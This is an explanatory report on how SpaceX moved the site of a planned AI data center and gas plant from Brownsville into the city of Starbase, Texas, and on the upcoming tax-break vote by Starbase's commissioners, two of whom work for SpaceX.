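# Starbase, Texas, as the site of SpaceX's AI data center and gas plant

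## Starbase, SpaceX and the proposed site

Starbase is a small city in Cameron County, at the southern tip of Texas, where the Gulf coast meets the Mexican border. The rocket company SpaceX, which Elon Musk leads, has its headquarters there and launches its Starship rocket from a pad near the beach. In November 2026 the city announced a public hearing on a property tax break for SpaceX, which wants to build a gas-fired power plant and a data center inside the city limits. The first phase would cost about $24 billion.

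The three members of the City Commission, Starbase's governing body, will vote on the request, and two of them work for SpaceX. Starbase is a company town, a place where one company is the main employer and landowner, but it is also a legal city that can levy taxes, regulate land and sign contracts. Besides the city's approval, a project of this size needs a state air permit, fuel, electricity and water, and other local bodies levy their own taxes on the same land. Starbase's status as a city helps SpaceX more with some of these requirements than with others.

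### How Starbase became a city

In 2014 Cameron County signed a tax agreement with SpaceX to encourage the company to set up operations there (Greenwood, 2026, *SpaceX seeks tax break from Texas city, led by SpaceX executives*). The launch area, including the few streets of houses known as Boca Chica Village, was then unincorporated, meaning it lay outside any city and had only the county for local government.

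Texas law lets the residents of such a settlement petition for an election on becoming a city. Residents petitioned, the county judge called the election, and on 3 May 2025 voters approved incorporation by 212 to 6. About 500 people lived within the proposed limits, and 283 of them were eligible to vote. Most of the eligible voters appear to have worked for SpaceX or lived with someone who did. Most of the people who worked at Starbase, however, lived elsewhere and had no vote. By 2024, Greenwood reports, the county was citing a figure, supplied by SpaceX, of more than 3,400 SpaceX employees and contractors at the site.

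The new city is a Type C general-law municipality, a form open under Texas law to communities of 201 to 4,999 people. A mayor and two commissioners govern it. As a general-law city, it has only the powers that state statutes give it. Brownsville, the much larger city next door, is a home-rule city, which means it has its own charter and may do whatever state law does not forbid.

Starbase has grown fast in area since then. In the autumn of 2025 it covered roughly 1,000 acres and had about 250 registered voters (Mosbrucker-Garza, 2026, *SpaceX's futuristic city of Starbase finalizes massive 7,100-acre annexation*). By 21 September 2026 the city had annexed another 7,133 acres, bringing it to about 8,100 acres, or nearly 13 square miles. The added land is largely undeveloped, so the number of residents has probably not grown nearly as fast.

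### How Texas divides power among cities, counties and the state

A Texas city can zone land inside its limits, deciding what kinds of building may go where, and can grant or refuse building permits. The county is the only general local government on unincorporated land, and it has limited powers. It maintains roads, runs courts and a jail, and collects property tax, but has no general power to zone. State agencies hold most environmental powers both inside and outside cities. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), for example, issues air and wastewater permits in both places. A city and a county each decide whether to give up their own share of taxes, and neither can give up the other's.

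*Cloudburst secures tax breaks for Central Texas data center* (Weilbacher, 2026) describes two cases that show how city and county powers differ. In February 2026 the city of San Marcos rejected a $1.5 billion data center on 200 acres within its limits, citing concerns about water supply. Brazoria County commissioners refused a tax abatement for Nightpeak Energy's proposed $3.5 billion data center campus, but they could not withhold permission to build, and Nightpeak will probably go ahead anyway. The difference matters across Texas because nearly half of the 248 or more data centers planned in the state would stand on unincorporated land, according to an analysis by The Texas Tribune.

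The city whose limits include a project's site therefore has the strongest local check on the project. For SpaceX's project, that city is now Starbase. Brownsville had jurisdiction over the land until the end of August 2026, and its commissioners released it at SpaceX's request.

### What the hearing notice contains

The public learned of the project from a legal notice rather than a company announcement. *Musk seeking tax breaks for $24B data center in SpaceX's hometown* (Hiar and Webb, 2026) reports that Starbase posted the notice on Friday, 6 November 2026. The first news stories, including *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center project in Starbase* (Garcia, 2026), followed four or five days later.

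In the notice, the city describes a "gas-fired power plant and super-compute facility" that SpaceX would build, own and operate. Nearly all the coverage calls the super-compute facility a data center, a complex of buildings that houses many computers and their power and cooling equipment. According to Greenwood, the tract covers approximately 444 acres within Starbase's limits. SpaceX expects to invest around $24 billion in the initial phase, and the notice allows for later expansion. The county estimates that SpaceX had invested a little over $3 billion in infrastructure at Starbase by 2024, so the initial phase would cost nearly eight times as much as the first decade of building there.

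The commissioners will consider two agreements at the hearing. One is a tax abatement, which exempts some or all of a property's value from tax for a set period under Chapter 312 of the Texas Tax Code. The other is an economic development agreement under Chapter 380 of the Local Government Code, which lets a city offer a business grants, loans or services. The hearing notice includes approximately how much SpaceX plans to spend, but Greenwood found neither the value nor the length of the tax break in it.

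Signs of the project had appeared earlier. In July, Reuters' *SpaceX plans Texas data center expansion, The Information reports* (2026) relayed a report, from unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the company was preparing at least one large new data center in Texas and had looked at several possible locations. When Brownsville released the land in August, SpaceX declined to say how it would use it, according to the San Antonio Current, although local activists were already arguing that the company planned a data center and a gas plant. On 3 November, three days before the notice went up, the local news site The 956 Report published details of an air permit filing for a large gas plant near the Port of Brownsville. Its article, *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026), left the plant's purpose open because SpaceX had not publicly explained it.

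### Why a rocket company builds data centers

SpaceX became an AI company in February 2026, when it acquired xAI, Musk's company that develops the Grok chatbot. The two companies tied the merger to plans for data centers in space, as The 956 Report notes, but xAI already relied on computers on the ground. Developers train a model like Grok by running very large numbers of specialized chips for weeks or months, and they need more chips to answer users. By acquiring xAI, SpaceX took on its need for chips and the electricity to run them.

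SpaceX's two existing data centers are around Memphis, Tennessee, and have about 1 gigawatt of computing capacity, according to Reuters. The industry measures data centers by the electricity they can draw, and a gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Hiar and Webb report that Musk brought in temporary gas turbines to get an AI data center running in Memphis. SpaceX now proposes to generate its own power from gas in Texas as well. The company had also advertised for a power plant engineer at Starbase with experience connecting generators to a data center on the same property, according to The 956 Report.

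### Where the site is

The data center would stand well inland of SpaceX's launch pad, although the name Starbase and some of the coverage suggest a site by the beach. *SpaceX to build $24 billion data center in South Texas, sidestepping moratorium* (KRGV, 2026) puts the project near the Port of Brownsville, a deepwater port that a ship channel connects to the Gulf. *Texas county blocks tax break for SpaceX data center* (Edwards, 2026) instead places it in the Starbase industrial complex, which it locates about 20 miles east of Brownsville, near Boca Chica Beach. That is a fair description of where the launch hub is.

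The most exact location comes from the air permit filing that a consulting firm sent to TCEQ for SpaceX on 8 September. SpaceX calls the site its "Boca Chica Facility", but The 956 Report places the coordinates roughly 13 miles west of the Starship launch pad, closer to downtown Brownsville than to the beach. The parcel lies north of Highway 4 (Boca Chica Boulevard), which runs from Brownsville to the coast. The applicant's map shows a long tract stretching from the road to the edge of the port, where petroleum tank farms line the channel.

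This is almost certainly the same land as the 444 acres in the hearing notice, though the second of the two steps in the argument is an inference.

The site in the notice is the land that Brownsville gave up. KRGV's *Brownsville commissioners approve 444 acre disannexation and SpaceX water agreement* (2026) reports that the city removed 444.45 acres from its limits, which matches the acreage in the notice. Garcia's *SpaceX to fund Brownsville water projects in exchange for land* (2026) places that tract near the port. Ardary's *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center on land Brownsville removed from city* (2026) and KRGV both report that the data center would go on this land.

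The second step, linking that land to the air filing, rests on circumstantial evidence. Hiar and Webb say only that the turbines are "in the same area" as the project. But the filing and the notice both describe a SpaceX gas plant beside the port, and the consultants submitted the filing ten days after Brownsville's vote. On one state form, SpaceX also gave the location's main industry code as 7374, the federal category for computer processing and data preparation, which would be an odd choice for a plant meant to serve rockets. *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026) counts SpaceX's permit among a batch of TCEQ approvals for on-site gas plants at data centers. The filing and the notice therefore probably concern one site and one project, though it would take a surveyor's comparison of the two boundaries to rule out a difference at the edges or a neighboring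 parcel for the turbines.

### The 10-gigawatt figure

Some headlines describe a project far larger than anything SpaceX has filed for. A Tom's Hardware headline, for instance, called it a "massive 10 gigawatt site". But 10 gigawatts is a goal for the whole company. Hiar and Webb report that Musk told SpaceX investors in October that the company planned to build at least that much AI computing capacity in 2027.

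The air filing covers 35 gas turbines on the land near the port, with a combined rating of about 748 megawatts. That is about 7 percent of Musk's goal and somewhat less than the capacity SpaceX already has around Memphis. The notice allows for later phases that could raise the total, but a tenfold increase would need far more generating equipment than the September filing covers.

### From September to the hearing

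The main events of the autumn of 2026, in order:

- **8 September:** SpaceX's consultants file with TCEQ for the gas turbines near the port.
- **September:** Governor Greg Abbott tells TCEQ to pause all permits related to data centers, Thomas reports.
- **21 September:** Starbase completes its 7,133-acre annexation.
- **3 November:** Abbott loses the governor's election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a longer pause on data center permits. Abbott stays in office until 19 January 2027.
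- **6 November:** Starbase posts the notice of the tax break hearing.
- **16 November:** TCEQ resumes data center permitting, according to the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen's *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026). That same week it approves SpaceX's 35 turbines.
- **By 18 November:** Cameron County's commissioners court, the county's governing body, votes 3–2 against opening talks on a county tax break for the project, Edwards reports.
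- **9 December, 7 p.m.:** The City Commission is due to hold its hearing in Starbase, where members of the public may speak. As of 6 December it has not taken place.

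## How the site moved from Brownsville to Starbase

In early August 2026, the site was vacant land inside Brownsville, next to the city landfill, and nobody could build there without Brownsville's permission. Brownsville then removed the land from its city limits (disannexation), and Starbase added it to its own (annexation). The land was in Starbase by 6 November, when Starbase posted its hearing notice. Reporters followed the disannexation closely, but the annexation is much harder to trace.

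### The votes in Brownsville

The mayor, John Cowen Jr., said SpaceX brought its proposal to Brownsville about a week and a half before the final vote, which would be around 19 August. The city's commissioners had to approve the ordinance twice. They held a public hearing and a unanimous first vote on 21 August, according to Govly's meeting summary, *City Commission Special Meeting 08/21/26* (2026). Cerca News' *Brownsville Advances Proposal to Disannex 444 Acres in Cameron County* (2026) reports that SpaceX told the city it wanted to expand its operations onto the land and would not launch or test rockets there.

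The final vote came on Saturday, 29 August, at a six-hour special meeting. Thirty members of the public spoke, some for and some against, and the commissioners again voted unanimously, releasing the 444-acre tract and the adjoining right-of-way. Water Technology's *Brownsville approves $220 million water infrastructure agreement with SpaceX* gives the legal description as part of Tract A, Share 7 of the San Martin Grant.

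Sheila McCorkle, SpaceX's vice president for Starship legal and regulatory issues, told the commissioners that SpaceX made the request because Brownsville provided no utilities or other services on the land, and SpaceX and Starbase could bring them in faster and more cheaply. She said the company also wanted to use the port and its ship channel. She did not tell the public what SpaceX would build. Cowen said he believed the company would carry Starship rockets across the land to barges bound for Louisiana, The Texas Tribune reports.

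SpaceX also insisted on a quick decision. The commissioners asked for 72 hours to deliberate, but McCorkle refused, according to the San Antonio Current. She said that if they did not approve the request that day, the company would withdraw its offer of money for water projects and look at opportunities at its other facilities. FOX 26 Houston's *SpaceX pledges up to $220M for Brownsville water projects after land de-annexation* (2026) quotes one commissioner, Tino Villarreal, asking "What's the rush?" McCorkle answered that SpaceX liked to do things as quickly as possible. Cowen publicly agreed that the process was rushed and called the offer "a take it or leave it deal", but he voted for it.

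### What Brownsville received

In return, SpaceX promised up to $220 million for water and wastewater projects under a memorandum of understanding that the commissioners approved at the same meeting. McCorkle had said SpaceX would not sign it unless the city also released the land.

The company was to put $40 million into an escrow account within 30 days of signing, for a plant that would clean wastewater to drinking standard and add about 8 million gallons a day to the supply. It would then make six quarterly payments of $30 million once the second project, the expansion of a desalination plant, could go ahead. The expansion would add about 10 million gallons a day. Together, the two projects would nearly double the water supply of Brownsville, which uses around 21 million gallons a day and takes 70 percent of it from the Rio Grande.

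The $220 million pledge is slightly less than the combined cost of the two projects, which KRGV reports are estimated at $40 million and $202 million. Even with $12.7 million in state grants, the city would be about $9 million short. Brownsville gets the pledged money only as the projects reach agreed milestones, so it could receive less than the full amount.

Cowen defended the vote by saying the city had given up almost nothing. He said in KRGV's *'I did not feel comfortable'* (2026) that the land was private and empty and brought in only $200 to $250 a year in city property tax. An earlier KRGV report put the property's total value at $3,968. The lost revenue was trivial on either figure, but the two cannot both be right, because the tax would then be at least 5 percent of the value and the Texas constitution caps a home-rule city's rate at 2.5 percent.

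The larger loss is the tax on whatever SpaceX builds there. SpaceX estimated the project's taxable value at $13.8 billion in its first year, according to a county presentation described in *Cameron County commissioners block tax break request for SpaceX's $24B data center* (Mosbrucker-Garza, 2026). At that value, every 10 cents of city tax per $100 would raise $13.8 million a year. Brownsville might have had to waive much of that to win the project, or SpaceX might have gone elsewhere. But the commissioners could not consider this revenue because SpaceX had not told them about the project.

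Cowen also argued that the land would have left Brownsville whatever the commissioners did, because SpaceX could have gone to court. Activists who attended the meeting told the San Antonio Current that McCorkle had said the company would do so if necessary. Section 43.141 of the Texas Local Government Code allows a court to order a disannexation when a city has failed to provide the services it owes an annexed area, but the petition must come from a majority of the area's qualified voters, and an empty tract has none. SpaceX may have had another legal route in mind, but on that section alone, Cowen seems to have given up a stronger legal position than he thought he had.

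### Why Brownsville had to release the land twice over

Redrawing the city limits would not have been enough for SpaceX, because every Texas city also has limited powers in its extraterritorial jurisdiction, a belt of land outside its limits. A city can review how owners there divide land into lots, for example, but it cannot zone or tax the land. Chapter 42 of the Local Government Code sets the belt's width by population, from half a mile for a city of fewer than 5,000 people to five miles for a city of 100,000 or more.

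Brownsville's ordinance removed the site from both its city limits and its extraterritorial jurisdiction, which extends five miles beyond the city limits because Brownsville has nearly 200,000 people. If the commissioners had removed the site only from the city limits, it would have become part of that jurisdiction, and Starbase could not have annexed it. A Texas city can annex only land that it owns or that lies in its own extraterritorial jurisdiction, which cannot expand into another city's without agreement.

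Brownsville had less power to refuse a cut to its extraterritorial jurisdiction, the belt of land just outside its limits, than to refuse the disannexation. That belt normally shrinks only with the written consent of the city's governing body. Since 2023, however, the owners of most of an area's land by value have been able to petition for its release, with some exceptions. If the city does not act on a valid petition within about 45 days, the release is generally automatic. Owners inside the city limits have no such general right, so SpaceX needed the city commissioners mainly for the disannexation, which a home-rule city like Brownsville carries out under its own charter and Chapter 43 of the Texas Local Government Code.

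### How Starbase took in the site

It is unclear when Starbase annexed the site or by what ordinance. The annexation must have happened between Brownsville's vote on 29 August and the hearing notice of 6 November, which places the site within Starbase's limits.

The site was probably not part of the 7,133-acre annexation that Starbase completed on 21 September. Before the site left Brownsville, the consulting firm Strategic Partnerships had already reported a plan to annex 7,133 acres, and the total was the same when Starbase finished. Adding another 444 acres should have raised it, unless a similar amount was removed. The firm also described the new land as reaching east to Boca Chica and south to the Rio Grande, while the site lies to the west.

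The two annexations probably also rested on different rules. For the larger one, Starbase used a procedure for areas with fewer than 200 residents, called C-4 after its subchapter of Chapter 43. City of Starbase's *c-4 Annexation* page calls the procedure consent-based and states that owners must request or agree to join. But the city can annex the property of people who object if it gets signatures from a majority of the area's registered voters and, when those voters do not own most of the land, from a majority of the landowners too. Mosbrucker-Garza writes that the annexation was not voluntary and that at least 12 of 280 property owners signed. Sofia Benavides, the area's county commissioner, thought the law clearly allowed the annexation, and said "There's nothing that we can do to stop it" in NPR's *Elon Musk's Starbase wants to expand in south Texas* (2026).

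For a single industrial tract, the simpler route is annexation at the request of every owner. The city and the owners sign a written agreement listing the services the city will provide and when. The city holds a public hearing, and its governing body passes an ordinance. Starbase most likely annexed the site this way. SpaceX had already said it wanted services from Starbase there.

The site is 13 miles from the launch pad, so a half-mile belt around the original town could not have reached it. Either Starbase had already grown westward, or landowners used a provision of Chapter 42 that lets them ask a city to extend its extraterritorial jurisdiction over adjoining land. The right-of-way that Brownsville released along with the tract may have helped connect the site to Starbase.

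### Who had to agree

The move involved no election at any stage, and the law did not require one. Brownsville's residents could speak at their city's meetings, but the disannexation was decided by a majority vote of its commissioners. An annexation at the owners' request would also have needed the approval of Starbase's City Commission, which had a SpaceX majority. The land had no homes, so it had no resident voters to consult.

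Accounts differ on who owned the land. KRGV, citing officials at the meeting, reported that it belonged to 48 families or trust members. jsalinas of the radio station KURV wrote in *Brownsville Commission Agrees To De-Annex Land Acquired By SpaceX* that SpaceX had recently acquired it. Both could be true if SpaceX had agreed to buy the land but had not yet completed the purchase. Starbase needed every owner's signature to annex the tract, so SpaceX's was enough if the company owned all of it at the time, but all 48 had to sign if they were still the owners.

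### The data center moratorium

Before SpaceX asked for the land's release, Brownsville had begun work on a data center moratorium, a temporary halt on accepting or approving applications, because of a different proposal. In July an unnamed company applied to convert the former Southwest Key facility, near the port, into a data center. KRGV's *Data center application withdrawn as Brownsville works on new policy* reports that the company withdrew after residents objected. Commissioner Nurith Galonsky said the city wanted a policy on water, electricity and distance from neighborhoods before any project went forward.

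At a workshop on 4 August, city leaders backed a 90-day pause on all data center projects while staff studied them and wrote rules. The city did not expect to finish adopting the pause until September, although KRGV's headline, *Brownsville puts data center projects on hold for 90 days*, suggested it had already started. Some residents wanted a longer pause, and The Rider, a student newspaper, reported on a letter asking for 180 days.

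State law makes this slow. A Texas city must hold two public hearings and two votes, at least four weeks apart, and the final vote needs a three-fourths majority, according to KERA News' *Data center moratorium takes first steps* (2026), a report on the same process in Fort Worth. City of San Antonio's *City Council Discusses Moratorium on Data Center Construction* puts the whole procedure at about three months and the first period at 90 days, with extensions up to 180. (Counties are on weaker ground: Hill County rescinded its moratorium after a lawsuit, as Goldenstein (2026), in *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*, reports.)

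The two processes in Brownsville overlapped:

| Date in 2026 | The land | The moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August | | Workshop backs a 90-day pause |
| About 19 August | SpaceX brings its proposal to the city | |
| 21 August | Commissioners approve the disannexation on first vote | |
| 29 August | Commissioners give final approval | |
| 1 September | | Date set for a workshop on putting the pause into effect |
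| 8 September | SpaceX's consultants file for gas turbines near the port | |
| By 8 October | | City completes its final public hearing |
| 15 October | SpaceX applies to the county for a tax break | |
| By 6 November | The site is in Starbase | |

KRGV's *Brownsville advances moratorium on data centers* (2026) still described the moratorium as "proposed" on 8 October, 40 days after the land had stopped being part of Brownsville. A month later, Garcia's story for The Texas Tribune had a headline about SpaceX "sidestepping" a moratorium, and KRGV also wrote that the project bypassed one. These reports suggest that the commissioners adopted the moratorium in between, though the date is unclear.

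"Sidestepping" is a fair description of the result, since a data center on this land does not have to wait for Brownsville's pause to end. The sequence is weaker evidence of what SpaceX intended, because no moratorium was in force on 29 August and a 90-day delay would have been a small obstacle for a project of this size.

Still, SpaceX had reason to expect the moratorium, because Brownsville had discussed it in public more than two weeks before the company made its proposal. Cowen asked to move the final vote to Tuesday, 1 September, the day of the next moratorium workshop, and SpaceX refused. Local activists argue that the timing was not a coincidence. After the vote, they found a SpaceX advertisement for a lawyer to work on a data center in Brownsville, whose duties included zoning, air permits and on-site power. The turbine filing, which has a data-processing code, is stronger evidence.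 It came ten days after the vote, and consultants rarely prepare an application for 35 turbines that quickly. SpaceX therefore probably had a power plant, and quite likely a data center, in mind when McCorkle spoke to the commissioners about the port.

Brownsville's draft rules would have been a bigger problem for SpaceX than the 90-day pause. The city was considering limiting each data center to five acres and requiring it to be at least a mile from neighborhoods, schools, hospitals, places of worship and other data centers, according to the San Antonio Current. The site is nearly 90 times that size, so if the city had adopted the limit, SpaceX would have needed an exception or a rule change to build the project there. Avoiding Brownsville's regulation in general is a more plausible motive than avoiding the pause, though nothing SpaceX has said confirms either. The company's stated reason,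 faster and cheaper services, may also be true.

### What the move changed

Starbase now decides what SpaceX may build on the site. Brownsville had zoned most of the tract for heavy industry and the rest for agriculture, and it could have changed the zoning or attached conditions to a data center. It was considering requiring special permits, landscaped buffers to reduce noise, and closed-loop cooling systems, which reuse their water. Brownsville can no longer impose any of these requirements or decide on building permits for the land. It also gave up its extraterritorial jurisdiction, so it cannot review how SpaceX divides the tract into lots.

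City property tax that would have gone to Brownsville now goes to Starbase, unless Starbase waives it. The county taxes the land whichever city it is in, so SpaceX had to ask the county separately for tax relief. It requested a 100 percent abatement over 10 years but did not get it, according to Edwards.

Starbase has also taken responsibility for city services, although SpaceX may still need water from Brownsville's utility. McCorkle told the commissioners that the $220 million did not guarantee the company a water supply.

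Brownsville cannot easily get the site back. It could annex the land again only if Starbase gave it up first, and Brownsville's residents cannot vote in Starbase's elections.

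## What the Starbase City Commission decides, and who sits on it

Starbase now has the powers over the site that Brownsville gave up. The City Commission sets the zoning and the other local rules for building there, and city staff issue permits under those rules. On 9 December the commissioners will vote only on the tax abatement and the related Chapter 380 agreement, so a yes vote would not by itself allow SpaceX to build anything. The company wants a full exemption from city property tax for 10 years (Giella, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX data centers face key votes on same day*).

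### The city's decisions on the project

State law mostly determines who makes decisions and when the public gets a hearing, and its rules for Starbase are the same as for any other general-law city.

| Decision | Who makes it | Public hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning of the site | City Commission, by ordinance | Yes |
| Plat, if SpaceX divides the land | City Commission, or staff if it delegates the task | Usually not |
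| Site development and building permits | City staff | No |
| Fire review and inspections | City staff or inspectors the city hires | No |
| Noise rules | City Commission, by ordinance | No, but the vote takes place at an open meeting |
| Gates and closures on city streets | City Commission | No, but the vote takes place at an open meeting |
| Tax abatement and Chapter 380 agreement | City Commission | Yes, on 9 December |

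The commissioners have the most discretion over zoning. Their zoning decisions must follow a comprehensive plan, and they must give public notice and hold a hearing before they zone land or change its zoning. If the owners of at least 20 percent of the affected or adjoining land protest a change in writing, the change generally needs approval from three-fourths of the governing body, which in Starbase means all three members.

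The site was still in Brownsville when Starbase drew its zoning map in 2025, and it is unclear how the commissioners have zoned it since. The city's heavy industrial district would suit the project. The commissioners have already approved a heavy industrial development of nearly 40 acres for SpaceX elsewhere in the city, according to The Texas Tribune.

Building work under a city tax abatement must conform to the city's comprehensive zoning ordinance if it has one, as Starbase does, according to Public.Law's *Tex. Tax Code Section 312.204*. SpaceX therefore needs suitable zoning for the tax abatement as well as for the construction.

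If the company splits the site into lots, it will generally need the city to approve a plat, which is a map of the new lots. Texas law gives the city 30 days to act and requires approval if the plat meets the rules, so the commissioners could not reject one just because they opposed the project.

Building permits follow a similar process, in which staff check the plans against the city's codes without a hearing. The City of Starbase's *Commission Updates* page links to checklists for commercial construction, site development, gates, on-site sewage and commercial inspections. It has no separate checklist for fire permits, which cities often handle as part of the building permit. Giella reports that SpaceX told the public in November that the project had already created more than 3,000 construction jobs. If those workers are on the site, the city has presumably issued some permits already.

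Starbase may also be able to relax its building rules for SpaceX. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that when the city backed two earlier SpaceX projects for a state tax refund, it listed "exemptions from unnecessary building code requirements" among the help it might offer businesses in the local enterprise zone, an area where the state encourages investment. Greenwood reports that the site is in the Cameron County Enterprise Zone, but there is no sign that SpaceX has asked for such an exemption there.

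Starbase worked on a nuisance ordinance in its first months as a city, according to Planning Magazine's *SpaceX Gets a Crash Course in Launching a Company Town*. Small cities often set noise limits in such ordinances, but the article gives no limit that would apply to 35 gas turbines.

The commission also decides who may put gates on city streets. It has less say over Highway 4, the main road to the site, because the state owns it and the Texas Department of Transportation controls access. A $192.4 million project will widen the highway.

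The commissioners could use the two agreements on the 9 December agenda to set conditions that the city's ordinances do not contain, such as noise limits at the property line or a cap on water use. SpaceX would have to accept them to get the tax break. The mayor, who normally signs such agreements for the city, is a SpaceX vice president.

### The 2025 zoning ordinance

Starbase began work on zoning almost as soon as it became a city. On 21 May 2025 it sent letters to hundreds of property owners and residents, according to a Brownsville Herald story reposted by Joe.My.God. (2025). The earliest commission meeting listed on the City of Starbase's *City Commission Meetings* page took place eight days later.

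The letter announced a hearing to determine whether recipients could lose the right to continue using their property "for its current use" (Fortune, 2025). One recipient was Homer Pompa, a disabled Vietnam War veteran whose land fell in a proposed mixed-use district. "Musk wants to take heaven away from me," he told The Washington Post (reprinted in Governing).

State law required Starbase to use the letter's alarming wording. Since 2023, Texas has made cities send that warning, in large bold type, when a zoning proposal would make an existing use of land nonconforming, meaning that the new rules would not allow it. Reason, citing The Washington Post, points out that owners can generally continue such a use after the zoning takes effect. The letter therefore overstated the immediate danger to people like Pompa, though the new zoning could still limit what they build in the future.

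The commissioners held the hearing at 9 a.m. on Monday, 23 June, and passed the ordinance unanimously over the objections of several landowners. It created a mixed-use district covering most parcels, a heavy industrial district covering SpaceX's sites, and an open-space district. At the same meeting, the commissioners approved requests to block access to several city roads, according to KRGV's *New zoning ordinance sparks property concerns in city of Starbase*. The mayor and the city administrator declined to answer the station's questions on camera.

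That day the city also published a letter to residents about its first month. The city had adopted 20 ordinances and approved more than 100 building permits, according to Tesla North's *Starbase Updates Citizens on City Progress in Letter* (2025). Its calendar shows only three commission meetings by then, including the one that morning.

### The three commissioners

Mayor Bobby Peden is SpaceX's vice president of Texas Test and Launch. He joined the company in 2013 as an engineer at its rocket test site in McGregor, Texas, and moved to Starbase in December 2023 to oversee testing and launches. Commissioner Jordan Buss is SpaceX's senior director of environmental, health and safety. He joined the company in 2023 from the energy industry.

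Lois Wallace, the other commissioner, does not work for SpaceX. She runs clinical trials remotely for a pharmaceutical company and has lived at Starbase with her husband since January 2022, according to the City of Starbase's *City Commission* page. Her biography describes her as caring deeply about the community, "especially the families of SpaceX employees".

On 3 May 2025, the same day they approved incorporation, voters elected Peden, Buss and Jenna Petrzelka, who had worked for SpaceX until July 2024. All three ran unopposed. Petrzelka resigned in December 2025 to focus on her family, and the city swore in her replacement on 8 January 2026, according to Hoodline's *Starbase City Hall Shakeup as SpaceX Town Burns Through Leaders Early* (2026). Peden and Buss, both SpaceX employees, were the only remaining members, so they presumably chose the replacement, Wallace, who is the only commissioner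 who does not work for SpaceX.

Wallace's first appointment was temporary. By May 2026 the city's website listed her as a commissioner and the interim post as a previous role, which suggests that she won a regular term that month. TXDirectory's *Jordan Buss* page lists Buss's first term as ending in May 2026 too, and he is still in office. The city may not have needed to hold a vote, since Texas cities can cancel an election when every candidate is unopposed.

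Terms in Texas general-law cities normally last two years. If Buss and Wallace began new terms in May 2026, their seats should next be on the ballot in May 2028. Peden's seat could come up in May 2027 if his first term was a full two years.

### City staff

The commissioners hire the people who run the city day to day. Kent Myers, an experienced city manager, was the first city administrator. His deputy, Cayetana Polanco, had replaced him by May 2026. She had co-founded a company that makes palm-recognition devices. Max Levin, who runs the city's economic development corporation, came from a federal foreign aid agency.

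None of the four staff biographies on the city's website in May 2026 lists a job at SpaceX. All four people live in Starbase, however, and SpaceX owned nearly all the houses in the original beach village when the city incorporated, according to The Texas Tribune's *SpaceX workers in South Texas vote yes to create City of Starbase* (2025). City employees who have never worked for SpaceX may therefore still depend on it as a landlord or as the employer of someone in their household. The biographies do not show whether any of the four do.

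### Where the city's money comes from

In May 2025 the commissioners arranged to fund the new city with an interest-free loan from SpaceX, to be repaid from property taxes, The Texas Tribune (2025) reports. KRGV puts the loan at $1.5 million and says that building permits were the city's only other income at the time. SpaceX would pay much of the property tax used to repay the loan. Leonardo Olivares, a former manager of several cities in the region, called the arrangement "a shell game" but said it was legal.

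The city calculated that it would need a tax rate of at least $0.1813 per $100 of property value to repay the loan. If it planned to repay the loan from one year's tax, it was assuming about $827 million of taxable property. SpaceX estimates that the project's taxable value will be $13.8 billion in its first year. At the same rate, the city would collect about $25 million from the project that year, nearly 17 times the loan. Starbase may charge a different rate now.

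The city probably also receives sales tax, because Levin's organization is a Type B corporation, which Texas cities normally fund with a voter-approved local sales tax. The city keeps some costs down by having Cameron County provide law enforcement and mosquito control.

The site had almost no taxable value until this year, so an abatement would hardly reduce the city's current income. But if the project needs roads, inspectors or fire protection and pays no city property tax, the city would have to fund them from SpaceX's other payments or from other taxpayers. Those taxpayers now include the owners of the land that Starbase annexed in September.

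### How the conflict-of-interest law applies

Chapter 171 of the Local Government Code allows Peden and Buss to vote on their employer's tax break if both first file a sworn disclosure.

The chapter applies to any official with a "substantial interest" in a business. Under the text of the Texas Legislature's *Local Government Code, Chapter 171*, an official has one if any of these is true:

- The official owns 10 percent or more of the business's voting stock or shares.
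- The official owns 10 percent or more, or $15,000 or more, of the business's fair market value.
- More than 10 percent of the official's gross income in the previous year came from the business.

Peden and Buss are full-time SpaceX executives, so they almost certainly meet the income test. Either could also meet the ownership test with $15,000 worth of SpaceX shares.

Before the vote, an official with a substantial interest must file an affidavit stating the nature and extent of that interest with the city's record keeper, who in Starbase should be the city clerk. The official must also abstain from any further part in the matter if the decision would have a special economic effect on the business, distinct from its effect on the public. A tax exemption for one company clearly has such an effect. On a larger council with one or two SpaceX employees, those members would have to leave the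 decision to their colleagues.

Under an exception in Section 171.004(c), an official who files does not have to abstain if most members of the body are "likewise required to file" and do so, disclosing similar interests in the same decision. Peden and Buss, two of Starbase's three commissioners, both receive SpaceX salaries. If both file, they may discuss the tax break and vote on it.

Peden can probably count himself toward the majority, because the sentence counts the members of the whole body and he is one of them. On a stricter reading, "likewise" refers only to the official's colleagues. Peden could then count only Buss, and one member out of three is not a majority. This reading is also unlikely because it would leave Wallace as the only person able to vote, and the commission could not act. Ross Fischer, an ethics attorney in Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the law is meant to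 prevent that outcome. He said the public gets to know about a conflict, but the conflict "should not disable the city from conducting its business".

Wallace may also have to file an affidavit before voting. The law treats an official as having a substantial interest if a close relative, including a spouse, has one. Her biography does not list her husband's employer. If he earns more than a tenth of his income from SpaceX, she would have to file, and all three commissioners would have a conflict.

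Chapter 171 replaced the older common law rule that an official's financial interest could invalidate a public contract, so opponents cannot rely on that rule. The Texas Attorney General concluded in opinion DM-279 that a governing body may make a contract in which one of its members has a substantial interest if the member follows the disclosure and abstention rules. A city can adopt stricter rules. An ordinance requiring commissioners to abstain from all votes on their employer would bind Peden and Buss, but the commission would have to pass it.

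If the Chapter 380 agreement commits Starbase to paying SpaceX, the law's rule on budget votes will apply later. The commissioners must vote separately on any budget item set aside for a contract with a business in which one of them has a substantial interest. The majority exception also covers that vote.

### What happens if an affidavit is missing

On a three-member commission, one missing affidavit could undermine a decision. If Peden files and Buss does not, only one member has filed, so the exception does not apply, and Peden must abstain even though he followed the disclosure rule. If both vote anyway, both have broken the law. An official who does so knowingly commits a Class A misdemeanor, which in Texas carries up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine.

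If a commission member breaks the rules, a court can set aside the decision to grant the tax break only if the measure would have failed without that person's vote. In a 3–0 vote, removing both SpaceX employees' votes would leave only Wallace's, which is too few to pass the measure. If the court removed one vote at a time, the measure would still pass 2–0. The statute refers to "the person" in the singular, but removing both votes together seems more sensible when two members break the same rule on the same vote. If Wallace voted no, removing either of the other votes would defeat the measure.

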